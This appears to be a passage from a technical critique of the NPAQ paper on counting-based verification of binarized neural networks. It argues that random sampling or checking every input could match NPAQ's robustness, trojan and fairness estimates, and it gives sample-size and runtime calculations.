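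### The case against sampling

In the NPAQ paper, Baluta and colleagues reject sampling on theoretical grounds. They prove that counting over BNNs is as hard as counting over arbitrary formulae. This implies that no method, including random sampling, can always estimate the count to within a chosen factor in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which is widely believed to be false. Such a method would have to return zero when a formula has no solutions and a nonzero number when it has at least one, so it would solve the same problem as a SAT solver.

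The theorem is about the worst case, such as a single bad input among 2¹⁰⁰. When 10% of inputs are bad, testing 240 random inputs gives a guarantee as rigorous as ApproxMC's. The theorem also applies to ApproxMC, which relies on a SAT solver for the hard part. The solver can take exponentially long, which is why NPAQ times out in practice.

They also give an example in which the number of draws needed grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For 100 input bits, that is about 10¹⁵ draws. But the example concerns whether two networks have similar output distributions, which NPAQ's experiments don't test. In the PROVERO paper a year later, Baluta and colleagues relied on sampling and described it as "preserving the formal guarantees of the white-box approach", meaning NPAQ.

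Part of the objection holds in practice, because sampling can't prove that a count is zero. If N random inputs produce no hits, one can say with 95% confidence only that the share of hits is below about 3/N. NPAQ proves when a formula has no solutions, which matters for robustness, where 125 of the 960 formulae have none. But a yes/no solver can prove this too, and so can checking every picture.

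### Running the network on every picture

For robustness, one can also avoid sampling error by checking every perturbed picture. NPAQ's four perturbation sizes cover about 79 million pictures around each digit, nearly all of them at five flips. A BNN runs quickly because a processor can compare 64 weights with 64 inputs in one operation. ARCH4, the largest network, needs about 1,000 such comparisons per picture. At roughly a microsecond per picture, one digit takes about 80 seconds on one core, and all 30 digits take about 40 minutes. NPAQ timed out on 17 of these 30 digits at five flips.

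The same run could score each answer against both the true label and the label predicted for the original image, to show how much the choice of reference label matters. The method slows down quickly as images get larger. For a 784-pixel digit, checking every image within four pixel flips would take more than four hours at the same speed. Decision diagrams are much faster.

### Which of the published shares were rare

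The lowest robustness average was 431 of 5,051 pictures, or 8.5%, for ARCH3 after adversarial training, so none of the averages describes a rare event. Individual images can have far lower shares, and many could be zero, but the regions are small enough to check every picture.

The trojan and fairness regions are too large for that, so these are the results for which sampling might have failed. Estimating the smallest trojan share, 0.15%, takes 16,000 sampled images. The lowest nonzero fairness share is the 2.07% of pairs for which ARCH1 lowers its prediction when the sex changes from female to male. Estimating it takes about 1,160 sampled pairs of records.

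Sampling would fail only for much rarer events. At a microsecond per run, one core can try about 86 billion inputs in NPAQ's 24-hour limit, enough to measure a share of about 3 in 10 billion to within the factor of 1.8. For smaller shares, a counter has an advantage, because NPAQ's running time depended little on the size of the count. Other samplers concentrate on rare events. Webb and colleagues built one for neural networks, but Baluta and colleagues point out in both papers that it lacks a guarantee like theirs.

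The only published entry that might be that rare is the 0.00% of pairs for which ARCH1 raises its prediction when "married" becomes "divorced". Finding no such case in 60,000 random pairs would establish as much as the rounded figure does. If a solver showed that the true count isn't zero, NPAQ's unrounded estimate would be useful, because the share could be far too small to measure by sampling.
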